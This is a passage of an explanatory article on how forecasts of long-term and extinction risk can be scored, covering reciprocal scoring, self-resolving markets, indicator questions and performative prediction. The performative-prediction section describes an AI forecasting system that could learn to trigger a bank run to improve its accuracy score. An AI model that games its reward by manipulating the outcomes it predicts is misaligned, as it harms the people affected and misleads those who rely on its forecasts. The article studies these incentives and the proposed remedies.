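Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on central estimates, and slightly but significantly worse when the researchers counted all five percentiles (p = 0.03). So the method can motivate people to forecast well. But the 17 superforecasters were competing to predict the real outcomes accurately, so everyone else's scores depended indirectly on those outcomes. Scores for extinction forecasts would not depend on real outcomes even indirectly.

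If both groups believe the risk is 0.4% and it is really 5%, they will all get excellent scores. A dissenter also has a reason to hide her view. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about matching the others, so her best forecast is a weighted average of her own estimate and the forecast she expects from them. If she believes 5%, expects the others to say 0.4% and cares nine times as much about matching them as about the truth, she should say 0.86%. The researchers avoid this conflict by assuming that her best guess about the others equals her best guess about the truth. They argue that good track records make a shared bias unlikely, but those records come from short-term questions.

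Private information creates the same problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each member of a 50-person group has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that everyone misses it. An unpublished test result inside an AI company would be much harder to find. If each member had a 0.1% chance of learning about it, no one in the group would find it 95% of the time, so an insider would score best by ignoring what she knew.

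### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

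Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This may be weaker support for the superforecasters than it seems, because their advantage came from predicting each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may know each other's views better.

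Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Reciprocal scoring rightly penalized them for misjudging other people's views, but that doesn't show they misjudged the danger. Their forecasts were extreme only on long-range questions. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them.

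Accuracy on resolved questions didn't settle the dispute either, because it had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Scoring people against the experts would reward answers near 3%, while scoring them against the superforecasters would reward answers near 0.38%. Those targets also depend on who was recruited. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common.

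The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to about one in 15 million, although the examples shown to respondents also differed. Experienced forecasters are probably less suggestible, but the institute hadn't run the same test on them. Outcomes would eventually reveal an error of that size on an ordinary question.

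### Markets that settle themselves

Economists call the general approach peer prediction. It pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays two people for agreeing, which encourages them to report what they think everyone knows. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a more sophisticated version that also combines everyone's information into one forecast.

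1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as a stand-in for the truth. Everyone except the last few people earns a reward for improving on the forecast before theirs.
4. The last few people get a flat fee.

If the previous forecast was y, a forecaster says x and the final forecast is r, her reward is

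r ln(x/y) + (1 − r) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

Suppose a trader raises a forecast of extinction from 1% to 3%. She earns 0.024 if the market closes at 4% and loses 0.009 if it closes at 1%.

The last forecast can stand in for the truth because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecasts and has evidence of her own. But a forecaster might try to mislead the people who come after her, so there must be enough of them to make her influence on the last forecast negligible. Suppose each person's evidence would look alarming 80% of the time if extinction were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. By the researchers' formula, 31 later forecasters would be enough to keep the final forecast she expects within 0.1 percentage points of her own belief. If the figures were 57% and 43%, which seems more realistic for evidence about extinction, it would take about 500.

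Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are rational, don't mind risk, share starting beliefs and have pieces of evidence that are independent of each other once the outcome is fixed. They also assume that each person has a minimum amount of evidence. All but the last of these assumptions are standard for ordinary prediction markets. If the assumptions fail, however, an ordinary market still pays out on what really happens.

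The tournament suggests that they fail for AI risk. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's current probabilities must agree. The experts and superforecasters argued for four months but barely changed their forecasts. Many forecasters also read the same few reports, so their evidence is far from independent.

In one of the other equilibria, everyone repeats the previous forecast, which earns them nothing but requires no work. Experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results, according to Srinivasan and colleagues. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a conventional market settled at its own closing price a bubble with no fundamental value. Researchers once used the closing price to settle a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, after the replications took too long.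 But the traders had expected real outcomes to settle the market, so their behavior doesn't show that the method works.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes that traders also submit evidence, and that this evidence, rather than the last forecast, settle the market. That would give a well-supported minority view a better chance. But someone still has to judge the evidence, and the paper concedes that the usual guarantees of peer prediction don't straightforwardly apply if the traders do it.

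### Using nearer questions as indicators

Organisers can also score forecasts on questions about nearer events that bear on the long-term risk. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include generating such questions, describes a good question as one whose answer would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together.

Suppose two forecasters both say there is a 20% chance that a developer will have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2030. One thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. The other thinks the chances are 0.1% and 0.01%. Their overall estimates of extinction are 2.8% and 0.028%, a hundredfold difference, yet they will get identical scores on the shutdown question. They disagree only about how likely extinction is with or without a shutdown, and nobody can score those estimates.

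To draw conclusions about the long-term risk from the indicator, an organiser needs either agreement on what the indicator implies or evidence that people who forecast indicators well also judge extinction well. The tournament has provided neither so far. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, they put the chance of extinction at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The experts who answered gave 2% in the tournament and 6% in the survey. (The two questions defined extinction slightly differently.) Learning that such AI had arrived would reduce the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about nine to six, but widen the gap from 1.8 percentage points to 5.

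The next large batch of tournament questions includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A Yes would clearly favor the experts' view of how fast AI develops, but the two groups could still disagree about how dangerous it is.

Indicator questions can still be worth scoring for their own sake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even if better methods help only with forecasts one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive.

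### When a warning changes the risk

The proofs that ordinary scores reward honest forecasts all assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as Boeken and colleagues note. But people publish warnings about catastrophes partly to prevent them.

Suppose an attack has a 40% chance if nobody issues a warning, and every percentage point in a public forecast prompts enough precautions to lower the chance by half a point. If the forecaster says x, the real probability becomes f(x) = 0.4 − 0.5x. The only forecast that remains true after publication is 26.7%. Her expected Brier score is

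(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)).

She couldn't change the last term before, because it comes from the event's own uncertainty, but now she can reduce it by making the outcome more predictable. She gets the best expected score by forecasting 32.5%, which lowers the real probability to 23.75%.

In this case the exaggeration makes people safer. But if the attack had a 90% chance without a warning, the honest forecast would be 60% and her best forecast would be 57.5%. By understating the danger, she would discourage precautions and make the attack slightly more likely. She has a reason to do this because the score rewards her for making the outcome more certain, whether that outcome is peace or an attack.

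Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of an AI system that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Customers read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the chance of a run equal to that forecast, so each would be honest. With their formula for customers' reactions, an honest 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. The forecast with the best expected score, 0.054, is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. A system trained to maximize its accuracy could therefore learn to cause a run by forecasting one.

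They prove that every strictly proper score has this problem in some situations, even when only one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%. The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Under the Brier score, if each point of forecast moves the real probability by at most half a point, the error is at most half the distance between the forecast and 50%. In the attack example, the error of the 32.5% forecast is exactly this maximum.

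For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed score can make the error as small as the organiser likes, but the penalties become extremely uneven. In the attack example, keeping the error below one percentage point with the exponential scores used in the proof would penalise a small misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10.

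Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training an AI system on the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, while treating the probabilities behind those outcomes as fixed. The system then gets no credit for influencing events, and under suitable conditions it settles on an honest forecast. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 30% would drift down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% would drift up to 90%. Training no longer favours causing a bank run to get a better score, but an unlucky starting point could still lead to one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate outcomes.

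### Paying for advice

Officials may also ask the forecaster what they should do. Suppose plan A leaves a 50% chance of disaster and plan B makes disaster certain. The officials will follow the forecaster's recommendation, then give her a Brier score for her forecast of what happens. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25 under plan A and zero under plan B, so she scores best by recommending the plan that makes disaster certain.

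In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which scores reward both good advice and honest forecasts. In this example, taking 1 point off her penalty if there is no disaster is enough. Plan A's expected penalty becomes 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, while plan B's stays at zero. In general, if the chance of disaster is p, her expected penalty is −(1 − p)², so she does best by recommending the safest plan and stating its risk honestly. Taking off less than 1 point would sometimes reward bad advice.

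The bonus works like a share in the officials' success. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that all suitable scores amount to giving or selling the adviser such shares. If the officials offer shares at a range of prices, the number she buys shows how well she expects the recommended plan to turn out on average. A score that also strictly rewards her for describing anything beyond that average, such as how uncertain the result is, will sometimes encourage bad advice. If there are several advisers, none should be able to bet against the plan, since they could then profit from its failure.

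If the outcome being forecast is extinction, the officials could pay her only if humanity survives. Suppose they pay her 1 − x², where x is the risk she stated for her recommended plan. If the plan's actual risk is p, her expected payment is (1 − p)(1 − x²). She still does best by recommending the plan with the lowest risk, but she also does best by claiming that its risk is zero.
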